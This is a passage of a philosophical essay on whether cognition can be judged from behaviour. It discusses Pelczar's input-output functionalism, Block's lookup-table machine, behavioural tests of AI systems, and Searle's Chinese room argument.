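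The evolutionary argument reaches the same conclusion by asking what brains are for.

1. The primary evolved properties of our brains are cognitive properties.
2. The primary evolved properties of our brains are those by which brains dispose our bodies to behave in advantageous ways.
3. So our cognitive properties are those by which our brains dispose our bodies to behave in advantageous ways.
4. The properties by which brains do this are their input-output properties.
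5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties.

The idea is that genes for building brains spread mainly because of what the resulting bodies do. Wiring affects what a body does only by affecting how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so there is little selection pressure for one wiring plan over another that produces the same dependence. Some plans use less energy or last longer, but selection favours those traits in every organ, so they don't explain why brains differ from lungs. Brains also regulate breathing and body temperature, so Pelczar restricts the first two premises to properties that have nothing to do with such automatic regulation.

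As Pelczar says, the first premise is again the one to deny. A critic can agree that natural selection favoured brains for the behaviour they produce and still hold that cognition is partly a matter of how they produce it.

Some words for what organs do name only a result, whereas others name a way of getting it. Wings evolved to generate lift, which a device can do by flapping or by spinning. "Digesting" seems to name a way of getting a result. An implant that discarded each meal and released exactly the right nutrients from a tank would do for the body what the gut does, but most people would say that it doesn't digest anything. Pelczar's arguments succeed if "planning" names only a result, like "generating lift", and his opponents are right if it names a way of getting one, like "digesting".

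He holds that the two arguments create a presumption, not a conclusive proof, and that an opponent must give a good reason to think some feature of the wiring is necessary for cognition. He examines several candidates, such as efficiency and the capacity to reason, and rejects them all, even for the lookup-table machine.

### Why the surface of the brain

Pelczar locates cognitive properties at the brain's input and output surfaces rather than in the body's movements. He supports this with cases that are awkward for other views.

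A totally paralysed person has no dispositions to move, but may have a brain exactly like a healthy person's and, surely, the same beliefs. So having a belief can't require a brain state that actually gives the body any dispositions. Armstrong's word "apt" allows for this, because the paralysed person's brain states could still bring about behaviour, given a working connection to a body.

But brains have too many such powers. Pelczar imagines that someone disconnects the brain of a sane man, Joe, from his body and reconnects it differently, so that his body now has the dispositions of an insane person's. Nothing relevant inside Joe's brain has changed, so it would be odd to say that he has gone mad. Yet his brain always had the power to produce insane behaviour, because it only needed different connections. If the power alone were enough, each of us would have all the beliefs and disorders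 that some rewiring of our nerves could make our bodies display.

Lewis, who invented cases like Joe's, responded by counting only what a brain state *normally* does in its owner's population. Joe's brain states do not normally lead to insane behaviour in humans, so Joe is sane. Pelczar objects by imagining that atoms assemble by chance into a lone person with a brain just like Pelczar's own but with Joe-like connections, whose body behaves as if voles were lizards. This person is the only member of the population, so the odd connections are the normal ones. Lewis's rule then implies that the person believes voles are lizards, although their brain matches that of someone who believes voles are mammals. If the person were paralysed instead, the rule would imply that they had no beliefs at all. Lewis accepted that such people could exist, far-fetched as the example is.

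Pelczar therefore wants properties that a brain has whatever body or population it belongs to. He chooses the activity of its sensory and motor neurons, and the way the motor activity depends on earlier sensory activity. One can express this dependence as a set of conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the motor neurons will be in a certain state a moment from now, given the present state of the sensory neurons. He calls these *perimetric* properties and his view perimetric functionalism. Joe keeps his perimetric properties after the rewiring, and the paralysed person shares those of the healthy one, so the view gives the right answer about both.

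Pelczar admits that his theory explains less as a result. Armstrong and Lewis could say what makes a state a belief, whereas Pelczar can say only that a brain whose perimetric properties resemble a known believer's has similar beliefs. If we found a spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, wired to nothing and unlike any we had met, we could not use his theory to work out what they were thinking.

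The move to the surface also weakens the link with behavioural testing. Zhao's φ depends on behavioural tests, so a totally paralysed person would presumably score 0 for planning, although on Pelczar's view that person may plan as well as anyone. To find out, a tester would have to record from the motor neurons, which are at the edge of the brain but still inside the head. Even on this most liberal version of functionalism, outward behaviour settles whether a function is realised only when the brain is connected normally to a body.

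Pelczar defends the view against another surgical thought experiment. Suppose a region of someone's brain is in one state whenever they believe a certain claim and in another whenever they disbelieve it. A surgeon switches the region from the disbelief state to the belief state, and at the same moment alters its connections so that the switch has no effect on the rest of the brain. Pelczar denies that the person has changed their mind, though many people would say they have. Pelczar compares the region to a wooden dowel that spins a magnet. Turning the dowel is accompanied by an electrical field as long as it grips the magnet, but we shouldn't expect a field once the dowel has come loose.

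The comparison shows that a past correlation between the region and the belief does not establish that they are the same thing. The belief also went together with perimetric properties in every earlier case, and by the same reasoning that does not establish that those two are the same. Pelczar accepts that the correlation leaves the question open. He adds that the person's testimony could not settle it, since the surgery leaves everything they say unchanged, and that introspection about beliefs is fallible. These points protect his view from refutation, but the positive case for it still rests on the causal and evolutionary arguments.

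### Inner processes as explanations of behaviour

Behaviour can serve as evidence however these disputes are resolved. *Beyond computational equivalence* (Palminteri and Wu, 2026) is mainly about consciousness, but its behavioural inference principle applies to cognitive processes in general. Under this principle, an agent that displays the right behaviour probably has the process. Palminteri and Wu offer it in place of what they call computational equivalence, the rule that a machine has a process only if it carries out the same computations that underlie the process in people.

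Applying that rule requires an explicit hypothesis about which computations matter and a machine whose workings one can read. The chess program Deep Blue might be readable enough, but language models are not. Researchers also do not agree about which computations underlie consciousness.

Palminteri and Wu's more interesting objection is that hypotheses about inner processes come from behaviour in the first place. Nobody has read a computation directly off a human brain. Psychologists observe choices, reaction times, eye movements and what people say, and then posit the inner process that best explains them. Anyone who insists on finding the computation inside a machine is therefore asking for verification that we have never had for people. Turing made a similar reply to Jefferson, but he appealed to the everyday courtesy of assuming that other people think, rather than to scientific method.

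Brain recordings also depend on behavioural evidence, because researchers first had to establish what a recording indicates by comparing it with behaviour. They could link alpha oscillations to sleep only because they already had behavioural signs of who was asleep. Palminteri and Wu still count recordings as evidence, and sometimes as sufficient evidence, as with patients who cannot move even their eyes. They accept that matching computations would also be sufficient, if anyone could demonstrate them, but claim that neither recordings nor matching computations are necessary.

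The principle probably suits planning and remembering better than it suits consciousness. Many people would object that they know their own experience directly and don't posit it to explain their movements. It is much easier to accept that we posit plans and beliefs to explain what people do. Pelczar draws this contrast between cognitive and conscious states.

Unlike Pelczar, who identifies cognition with input-output properties, Palminteri and Wu accept computational functionalism, the view that a cognitive process *is* a certain computation. They regard behaviour as the way to find out about that process. Their approach requires a hypothesis about which process produces the behaviour, and tests designed to detect that process in particular. They distinguish their principle from behavioural equivalence, which treats similar behaviour as sufficient without any such hypothesis.

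Even with this principle, they judge that current language models are very likely not conscious, partly because each conversation starts afresh and because the models deal only in language. Both reasons are now weaker, since some assistants carry memories from one conversation to the next and many models handle images and sound. A judgement based on such evidence should change as the evidence does, and they accept this.

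A behavioural standard may be easiest to defend for intelligence. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough,

- general, meaning appropriate in many different circumstances;
- flexible, so that it changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed;
- adaptive, so that it changes suitably in the light of past experience.

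He wants a notion that psychologists, AI researchers and students of animal behaviour can share, and any requirement about inner mechanism would favour some species or some kind of machine before the research began. He presents the list as an operational characterisation, not a definition, so it only has to be useful for actual systems and realistic future ones. An outlandish counterexample such as the lookup-table machine therefore does not damage it. For people who are permanently unable to act, he would rely on other considerations, such as whether they belong to a kind that typically behaves intelligently.

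Coelho Mollo does not extend this treatment to cognition, which he thinks consists of inner processes, most plausibly computations over representations. He therefore supports behavioural tests for one important concept, but leaves planning and remembering, understood as cognitive processes, to be studied by examining a system's inner workings.

### From answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025) put much more weight on everyday observation. In *Going Whole Hog*, they argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, goals and plans, but set aside the question of consciousness. They start from an observation they think anyone can make, that when ChatGPT is asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They infer the rest through a chain of ordinary connections. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever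 knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anything with intentions has goals.

The authors insist that they are not functionalists and make only the evidential claim. Imaginary systems that talk without understanding are therefore no more of a problem for them than Putnam's perfect actors are for a doctor. A sceptic has to identify a specific feature whose absence rules out a mind and show that language models lack it.

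Cappelen and Dever think we don't need a theory of understanding before crediting ChatGPT with any. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about the grammar of every human language.

They also argue that people are very good at detecting minds by observation and would be right well over 99 per cent of the time, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for something that thinks, or a colleague for something that doesn't. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot that used simple rules to produce canned replies, fooled people only briefly.

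That success rate comes from a world in which the things that held fluent conversations were people. A detector can be almost perfect there because it responds to something that usually accompanies a mind, and then fail when one occurs without the other. Cappelen and Dever see this problem and reply that our detection doesn't seem to depend on a familiar body, because we readily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. But this shows only how easily the detector is triggered. To show that it is accurate about strange creatures, we would need cases we could check independently. Agreement among millions of users doesn't help much either if they all rely on the same sort of detector.

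### What shared biology adds

We never have to judge human cognition from behaviour alone. When a pupil solves an equation, the teacher can assume that the pupil has roughly the same kind of brain as other pupils and has learnt in roughly the same way. According to Vorobeva and colleagues, we lose this background assumption with artificial intelligence.

Palminteri and Wu build background knowledge into their principle, which they express with Bayes' rule. What we already know about a system determines how likely we think it is to have a given process before we see any behaviour. For consciousness, they set this starting probability at effectively 1 for other humans, very high for other primates, lower for molluscs and insects, and low for language models, which are physically unlike us and belong to a class with no known conscious members. On this account, biology affects how much behavioural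 evidence we need, but we don't have to find matching computations.

If the starting probability that other people are conscious really is 1, behaviour adds nothing to the evidence that they are, and the human case can't serve as a model for inferring consciousness in machines. Behaviour instead establishes more specific things, such as whether someone is awake. Similarly, we take it for granted that adults can plan and use their behaviour to learn what they are planning and how well, whereas with a machine the open question is whether it plans at all.

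Shared biology has limits as evidence too. Intelligent animals have broadly similar brain wiring, with the octopus a possible exception. They also have similar input-output properties, so, as Pelczar points out, we can't tell from their similarity whether intelligence depends on the wiring or on the input-output properties. I can safely assume that another person thinks because their brain resembles mine, without knowing which part of the resemblance makes the assumption safe.

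Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens who share no biology with us. They step out of a spaceship, speak English, answer our questions and tell jokes. We would conclude, without dissecting one, that they understood English. This seems right, and it shows that behaviour can support such a conclusion without a shared ancestry or a similar childhood.

The aliens differ from language models, though, because we know of no way for an alien to converse well in English except by understanding it. Language models are trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, so a model might produce a sensible answer because people have written many similar ones. Palminteri and Wu recognise this problem of mimicry. It is a better objection than the lack of shared biology because it offers another explanation for the behaviour.

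Their remedy is to discount any behaviour that training alone would lead us to expect, and to look for tests on which mimicry and the real process would give different results. Turing's oral examiner does much the same by asking questions whose answers the student can't have memorised. With a language model, the examiner first needs to know what text it was trained on. This is a fact about the model's history rather than its behaviour, but the examiner can learn it without understanding the model's inner workings.

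## The case that the inner process matters

Questions like those of Turing's oral examiner are a good test only if the answers were not prepared in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine whose makers have prepared it for every question, and uses it to argue for psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other not at all. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others.

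Refuting a crude behaviourism would not have proved much, so Block begins by building the best version he can.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest behavioural account defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. On this definition the test cannot be wrong, so it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that failed because of a blown fuse was intelligent anyway. Block therefore replaces passing with a disposition to pass, which a system can have even if it fails a particular test, and which a lucky pass does not prove.

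A human judge is still part of the definition, and judges make mistakes in both directions. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one, as Block illustrates with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. Joseph Weizenbaum invented it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Whether a machine thinks surely can't depend on how gullible its interrogators are, so Block removes the judge. He doubts that anyone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, but he grants the behaviourist that assumption. Conversational intelligence then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

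That still leaves out some intelligent systems. A paralysed person isn't disposed to reply to anything. Putnam's perfect actors, who feel pain but never show it, have counterparts here too, such as a machine that hides its intelligence because it believes that showing it would be against its interests. So Block makes one more repair, from a disposition to a capacity:

- A system has a disposition to tell the time if, when someone asks, it tells them.
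- It has the capacity to tell the time if, when someone asks *and its inner condition is right*, it tells them.

The right inner condition might include a wish to answer, working nerves or, in a machine, an intact fuse. So the paralysed person and the secretive machine both have the capacity. A strict behaviourist might object to including inner conditions in the definition, even ones described in purely physical terms. Block allows them because he wants to show that even this generous version fails.

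Putnam's perfect pretenders behave as if they are in pain but feel none, which shows that the right behavioural disposition is not sufficient for pain. But it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, since the pretence itself seems to require intelligence. Block accepts this, so the traditional objections do not refute the claim that a capacity for sensible replies is sufficient for conversational intelligence, and he needs a new kind of counterexample.

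### The tree of conversations

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who store a sensible reply to every remark an interrogator might make at any point in these conversations. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

In a small invented example, the interrogator can choose between only two remarks at each turn, and the test ends after two exchanges.

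| Opening remark | Stored reply | Next remark | Next stored reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you garden? | I did until my knees went. | What did you grow? | Beans, mostly. |
| Do you garden? | I did until my knees went. | What happened to your knees? | Sixty years of gardening. |
| Is it raining there? | It was at breakfast. | Did you get wet? | No, I stayed in with the cat. |
| Is it raining there? | It was at breakfast. | What did you eat? | Toast, as usual. |

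If the interrogator opens by asking about gardening, the machine finds that remark, copies out the reply stored beside it, and then searches only the branches that follow. When the interrogator later asks about knees, the machine matches that string of letters and copies out another, "Sixty years of gardening". The reply seems to show that the speaker remembers how the conversation began and has a dry sense of humour, but a programmer thought of the joke, perhaps years earlier.

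The miniature holds six replies, two to the openings and four to the remarks that follow. With n possible remarks at each turn and k exchanges, the machine needs n + n² + … + nᵏ replies, so a thousand possible remarks and three exchanges require just over a billion. Nobody could build the full machine, but Block thinks it is enough that it is logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

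The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it has the capacity that the repaired behaviourism requires. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. If he is right, the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and psychologism is true.

Block does not think this reasoning rules out intelligence in every machine that people design. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's although the parents had a lot to do with it. With the lookup-table machine, somebody else thought of each sentence it produces. A two-way radio also passes on another person's sentences, but that person hears the question. The programmers never receive what the interrogator types, so the machine, unlike the radio, has its own capacity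 to reply.

In a footnote, Block adds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers. So the machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary kind, and the programmers only explain how something so simple can look clever.

The example also extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Having such eyes would not make anyone unintelligent, and only finitely many sequences of these pictures are possible in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, list a response to every possible stream of sensory input and put the list in a robot. Pelczar describes a version that replaces a person's brain. A computer receives signals from the body's senses and looks them up in a spreadsheet with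 three columns: the incoming signal, the signal to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer needs many sheets because with only one, the body would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection requires a flaw in the behaviour, but Block stipulates that the replies are sensible whatever the interrogator says. The objection probably works better against the typing machine, which handles only sentences, than against the robot.

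### Why internal-role functionalists can agree

The spreadsheet machine has the same input-output properties as the brain it replaces. An input-output functionalist therefore has to say that it thinks exactly what the brain's owner would have thought. Anyone who cannot believe this has a reason to reject input-output functionalism.

Internal-role functionalism has no such consequence, because it also requires the right relations among inner states. For example, believing that it is raining and believing that rain makes roads slippery should together tend to make one expect slippery roads. The lookup-table machine has nothing corresponding to these separate states, only a current position in the tree, which changes with each remark. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, agree with Block about the machine but remain functionalists. They defend common-sense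 functionalism, which takes the causal roles that define mental states from our everyday understanding of the mind, and they think this understanding already rules the machine out.

Block also challenges a defence that some functionalists had given of their theory. In response to other strange cases, they had said that inner differences are irrelevant to intelligence as long as actual and possible behaviour stays the same. If psychologism is true, this defence fails.

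Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, so it can exclude the lookup table and still admit many designs unlike our own. Block suspects that philosophers reject it partly because it can sound like prejudice against minds that work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. Perhaps one species draws inferences directly in its everyday language, using complicated rules, while the other first translates each sentence into a logical notation, which takes effort but makes the rules simpler. It would be crude chauvinism to deny on these grounds that the Martians are intelligent, but psychologism does not require us to deny it.

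Another complaint is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about the inner process. He replies with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking Black on one board and White on the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Someone who discovers this will stop thinking of Jones as a genius, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

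The story shows that we already let facts about method overturn a judgement based on performance. But Jones also lacks the capacity for good chess, as anyone could find out by giving him a single opponent, so the story does not show that we would do the same if he had that capacity.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson offer a closer parallel in a chess player who consults a chart of experts' best replies to every possible move. This player can play well without being any good at chess. A change in the rules would make the chart useless, but the experts could have added branches for rule changes too. Someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table also does not fully understand what a square root is. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson see the verdict on the lookup-table machine as a natural extension of these cases. In ordinary life, though, reliance on a chart or table eventually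 shows, when the player loses the chart or the table runs out. An input-output functionalist can say that this is why we judge those people as we do, and that the judgement no longer applies when the table is complete and built in.

### What the machine lacks

Block says the machine's processing lacks "richness". He suggests that this may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he cannot say much more. He doesn't think he needs to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one. That is fair as a refutation, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which inner processes to look for.

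One of Block's later examples leads him to doubt that unintelligent systems that behave intelligently have any interesting kind of processing in common. He describes a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of someone's psychology. The computer works out what that person would say, and the robot says it. This processing is complex, but Block suspects, without giving a full argument, that calculating the result of someone's thinking is not itself thinking.

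Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give the more definite answer that a thinker's later states have to develop from earlier ones in the right way. If a brain scientist inserts a probe into someone's head and causes the thought that completes a famous proof, the thought is no sign of that person's intelligence, because it did not develop from what they had been thinking. In the lookup-table machine, hardly any state develops from earlier ones. The machine's past affects which entries it consults next, but not what those entries contain. The words "Sixty years of gardening" were in the tree before the conversation began. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another page for the sauce, where the ingredients of the sauce do not depend on the duck recipe.

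Pelczar replies that the machine does depend on its past, because its response depends on which sheet is open, and that depends on earlier sheets and inputs. He thinks the only real difference from a brain is that a description of every possible stage exists in advance, and that this cannot matter by itself. If a demon with perfect knowledge of physics had written down, before Pelczar was born, every way his brain might ever respond to input, Pelczar would still have a mind.

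Unlike the spreadsheets, the demon's notebook has no effect on what happens, so Pelczar changes the story. In the new version, his brain cannot move from one state to the next by itself, so at each moment the demon looks up the appropriate state in the notebook and puts the brain into it. Many early modern philosophers thought God connected all causes and effects in something like this way. They may have been wrong, but their theory does not imply that nobody could believe it.

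This is a good reply to the condition as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson state it. If the demon's help leaves Pelczar's beliefs intact, thinking does not require each state to produce the next by its own power, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson need to say what else "the right way" involves. But the story supports the spreadsheet machine less than it seems to, because the demon puts a whole brain state in place at each moment, with all the organisation that a brain normally has, while the machine changes only which sheet is open. An internal-role functionalist can drop the requirement about how one moment leads to the next and ask instead whether the system has separate states for separate beliefs.

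That demand is easiest to defend for reasoning. In Pelczar's example, someone believes that the rooster is crowing, and that if the rooster is crowing the sun is about to rise. They infer that the sun is about to rise. For this to be an inference and not just three thoughts in a row, the last belief has to depend on the first two. Someone who concludes from the rooster's silence that the sun is *not* about to rise has reasoned invalidly, but has still reasoned, provided the conclusion depends on the premises.

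Pelczar thinks the machine meets this condition. Mainstream functionalists say that beliefs are states deep in the brain's wiring, and that in an inference one of these states depends on others. Pelczar keeps this account but replaces those states with input-output states. The machine has the same input-output states as the person it replaces, and they depend on one another in the same way, so on his account it reasons as much as that person does. He does not settle what this dependence is, but one option he mentions is that someone who believes the premises is very likely to believe the conclusion too.

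The machine meets that standard, but the standard seems too weak. In every edition of a good railway timetable, the connecting train leaves a few minutes after the other train arrives, so anyone who knows the arrival time can predict the departure time. But the printed departure time does not depend on the printed arrival time, because the planner set both. The machine's apparent beliefs about roosters and sunrise go together in much the same way, because whoever filled in the sheets matched them. When the rooster crows, the machine opens a new sheet and at once behaves as if it believed both that the rooster is crowing and that the sun is about to rise, but nothing in the machine leads from one belief to the other.

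Pelczar could reply that a belief is a state of the whole brain, wiring included, and that its input-output properties are just what make it a belief. He could then borrow whatever mainstream functionalists say about inference. But if the borrowed account requires relations between inner states that the spreadsheets lack, the machine has all the person's beliefs and never infers anything. Inferring is a cognitive activity, so the two would differ cognitively despite having the same input-output properties, which input-output functionalism rules out. The reasoning condition is therefore a more serious problem for Pelczar than the condition about earlier and later states. It isn't decisive, because he can insist that the weaker kind of dependence is all that reasoning ever involves, in people as well as in machines.

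Perhaps the machine lacks efficiency. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure on which a table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m ÷ (m × b). A table of 1,024 ten-bit entries scores about 0.001, and doubling the number of entries roughly halves the score. A very large table scores close to zero, however convincing its replies. Pelczar discusses a similar proposal, that intelligence is proportional to a system's use of data compression, and answers that compression only saves resources, so a wasteful mind would still be a mind. This seems right about saving space for its own sake, but a short rule can usually replace a long table only because it uses some regularity in the subject matter. A system that uses the regularity differs from the table in more than the space it takes up.

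### Test scores and claims about understanding

Nobody will ever meet a complete lookup-table machine, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever researchers test an AI system. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) distinguishes claims about performance, such as that a model answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly, from claims about constructs, such as that it understands language. A construct is a property that psychologists measure with a test but do not equate with the score. A model might reach a correct answer by breaking the problem into parts and applying a principle to each, by recalling a nearly identical problem from its training, or by exploiting the wording of the multiple-choice options. The score is the same in each case, so it cannot show which of these happened. Asking the model to write out its steps doesn't settle the matter, because those steps are also output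 and may not reflect how it reached the answer.

Konigsberg wants AI research to follow psychology, which from the late 1950s kept using behavioural evidence but stopped treating it as sufficient. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid object from different angles. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, as if they were turning the object in their heads at a constant speed. Recording only whether their answers were right would not have revealed this pattern.

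Konigsberg's AI example is a 2023 study in which Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In some conditions the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models fell by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who understands the arithmetic should be able to ignore the extra sentence, so the drop suggests that the models were matching familiar patterns. (The models are very old by now, and the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about current AI systems.)

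Reaction times and wrong answers to arithmetic problems are both behaviour, although Konigsberg describes such tests as going beyond the behavioural framework. Both examples show that a better behavioural test can separate mechanisms that a simple score cannot. They make a strong case against inferring reasoning from a benchmark score. An input-output functionalist can accept this, because systems that respond differently to an irrelevant sentence have different input-output properties. The case for psychologism requires a pair of systems that no behavioural test could tell apart, for which Konigsberg cites Block's machine. The proposal to examine a model's internal circuits as well is sensible whichever side is right about the machine, because real tests are always finite.

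Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), approach the dispute by asking what understanding is. On ability-based accounts, it consists in performance or a range of behaviour, while on model-based accounts it consists in something inside the system, such as a representation of how the parts of the subject matter depend on one another. In these terms, Zhao's φ is an ability-based measure, and Zhao's requirement of structural correspondence is model-based.

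They illustrate the difference with two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets only 76 per cent of the answers right, compared with 83 per cent for LOOK-UP. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. An equally imaginary Dr Decode disagrees, because only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The two doctors agree about the scores, but Dr Benchmark considers performance at least part of understanding, whereas Dr Decode considers it indirect evidence of understanding.

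An ability-based account can still favour EQUATION if it counts performance on new cases as part of the ability. If LOOK-UP has entries for two and three seconds but none in between, it has no answer for two and a half seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. Like Zhao's requirement of generalisation, this criterion does not exclude Block's machine.

Model-based accounts can exclude the machine, but they have to specify which internal properties count. Having the right properties is also not enough. Chen and colleagues point out that we might hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapply it, even if research showed that their brain encodes the law.

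Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts, and they allow that "understanding" may have several senses. One could then say that the lookup-table machine understands conversation in the ability-based sense but not in the model-based one. Block would reject this because he thinks the machine has no intelligence. Pelczar would reject it for the opposite reason, since he thinks that a machine with the input-output properties of a person's brain has all of that person's intelligence.

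## The case that a functional match can leave something out

An internal-role functionalist can dismiss the lookup-table machine because its inner states are not related in the right way. That doesn't answer critics who grant a system all the right relations but still think it lacks understanding, experience or history.

### A program without understanding

Searle's argument about understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could do the same because they contained general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands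 such stories.

John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A second batch arrives, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for handing back certain symbols in response. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He can also answer questions about stories in English, but he does that by understanding them.

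The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle argues that a person could follow whatever formal rules a programmer writes without understanding, so a better program would not help. The argument is therefore also a challenge to internal-role functionalism, at least if the roles are those of a program. Searle extends it to a simulated brain, in which the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand them.

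According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

This answer assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Block and the philosopher David Cole both reject that assumption and think the result would be more like two people in one head. In an example of Cole's described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer will not be about Searle's breakfast, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing it. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different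 memories and a denial that it knew any Chinese. On Cole's view, a running program might create a mind distinct from whoever or whatever runs it, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese would not show whether that mind understands the language.

Searle anticipated the suggestion that a separate subsystem understands Chinese. He replied that the subsystem would know only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", and that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it passes the test in dispute. He is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to believe that anything in the room understands Chinese. But his thought experiment shows only that *he* doesn't understand it, and strong AI needs only that something does. The argument therefore leaves functionalists about where they were, still needing a positive case from elsewhere.

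Searle's suggestion that he could memorise the room's contents is a greater problem for extended-mind theorists. If Otto can keep his ability to recall addresses by moving them into a notebook, then Searle should gain the room's abilities by memorising its contents. They could reply that the memorised rules have no connection with anything else Searle believes or wants. Zhao's criteria would support this reply, because Searle and the rulebook don't adapt to each other.

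### The robot reply and Zhao's assistant

Most of us know what hamburgers are because we have seen and eaten them. Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but think the same computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs and could act in the world.

Searle responds that anyone who gives this reply concedes that cognition is more than manipulating symbols, since they are adding causal relations with the outside world. He also argues that the addition doesn't help, because he could sit inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some he hands out would move the legs, but he would know neither fact and would just be following more rules.

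Zhao claims that AI assistants satisfy the robot reply because they are in feedback loops with users and environments, and adds that Searle acknowledged this reply as the strongest counterargument. But Searle rejected the reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought it no stronger than the systems reply. Showing that assistants fit its description therefore does not answer him. His response to it applies easily to an assistant, since a user's messages, corrections and diary entries all reach the assistant as more symbols, which a man in a room could process by rule.

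Zhao needs a reason to think Searle was wrong about the robot, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor offered one. Fodor agreed that running the right program is not enough to produce beliefs. But he argued that a man sitting in a robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, and that the failure of one link doesn't mean every link would fail. This seems a good reply, although it doesn't specify which links are the right ones.

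Zhao's causal coupling probably does not provide the links between symbols and the things they stand for that the robot reply requires. It requires that changes in the assistant affect this particular user's behaviour. An assistant could have a strong and personal influence on when someone visits the dentist even if its only contact with dentists was through text. An assistant that used a camera, or made bookings and learned how they turned out, would be a better candidate for having such links.

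An assistant's user also already understands the words they exchange. When the two plan a dinner well, the only understanding involved may be the user's. Searle said the man inside his robot was the only thing there with a real mind, and he could say the same about the user. Zhao could reply that a component needn't understand anything by itself, just as no single neuron understands English. This is a fair reply, but it is a version of the systems reply and doesn't depend on the robot reply.

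### What the man in the room lacks

Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as we didn't know how it worked. He thought we would withdraw that judgement if we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. When asked how he knew that other people understood anything, he replied that the problem was what he attributed to them, not how he knew they had it. The Chinese room is therefore an argument against the constitutive claim, and it weakens the evidential claim only where we know that a program produces the behaviour.

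Understanding sounds like a cognitive function, so if Searle is right, a system could have a high φ for communication without understanding anything. But it is unclear exactly what the man lacks. Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* separates three things people might mean by understanding: internal representations that reflect the structure of the world, access to one's own internal states, and subjective experience.

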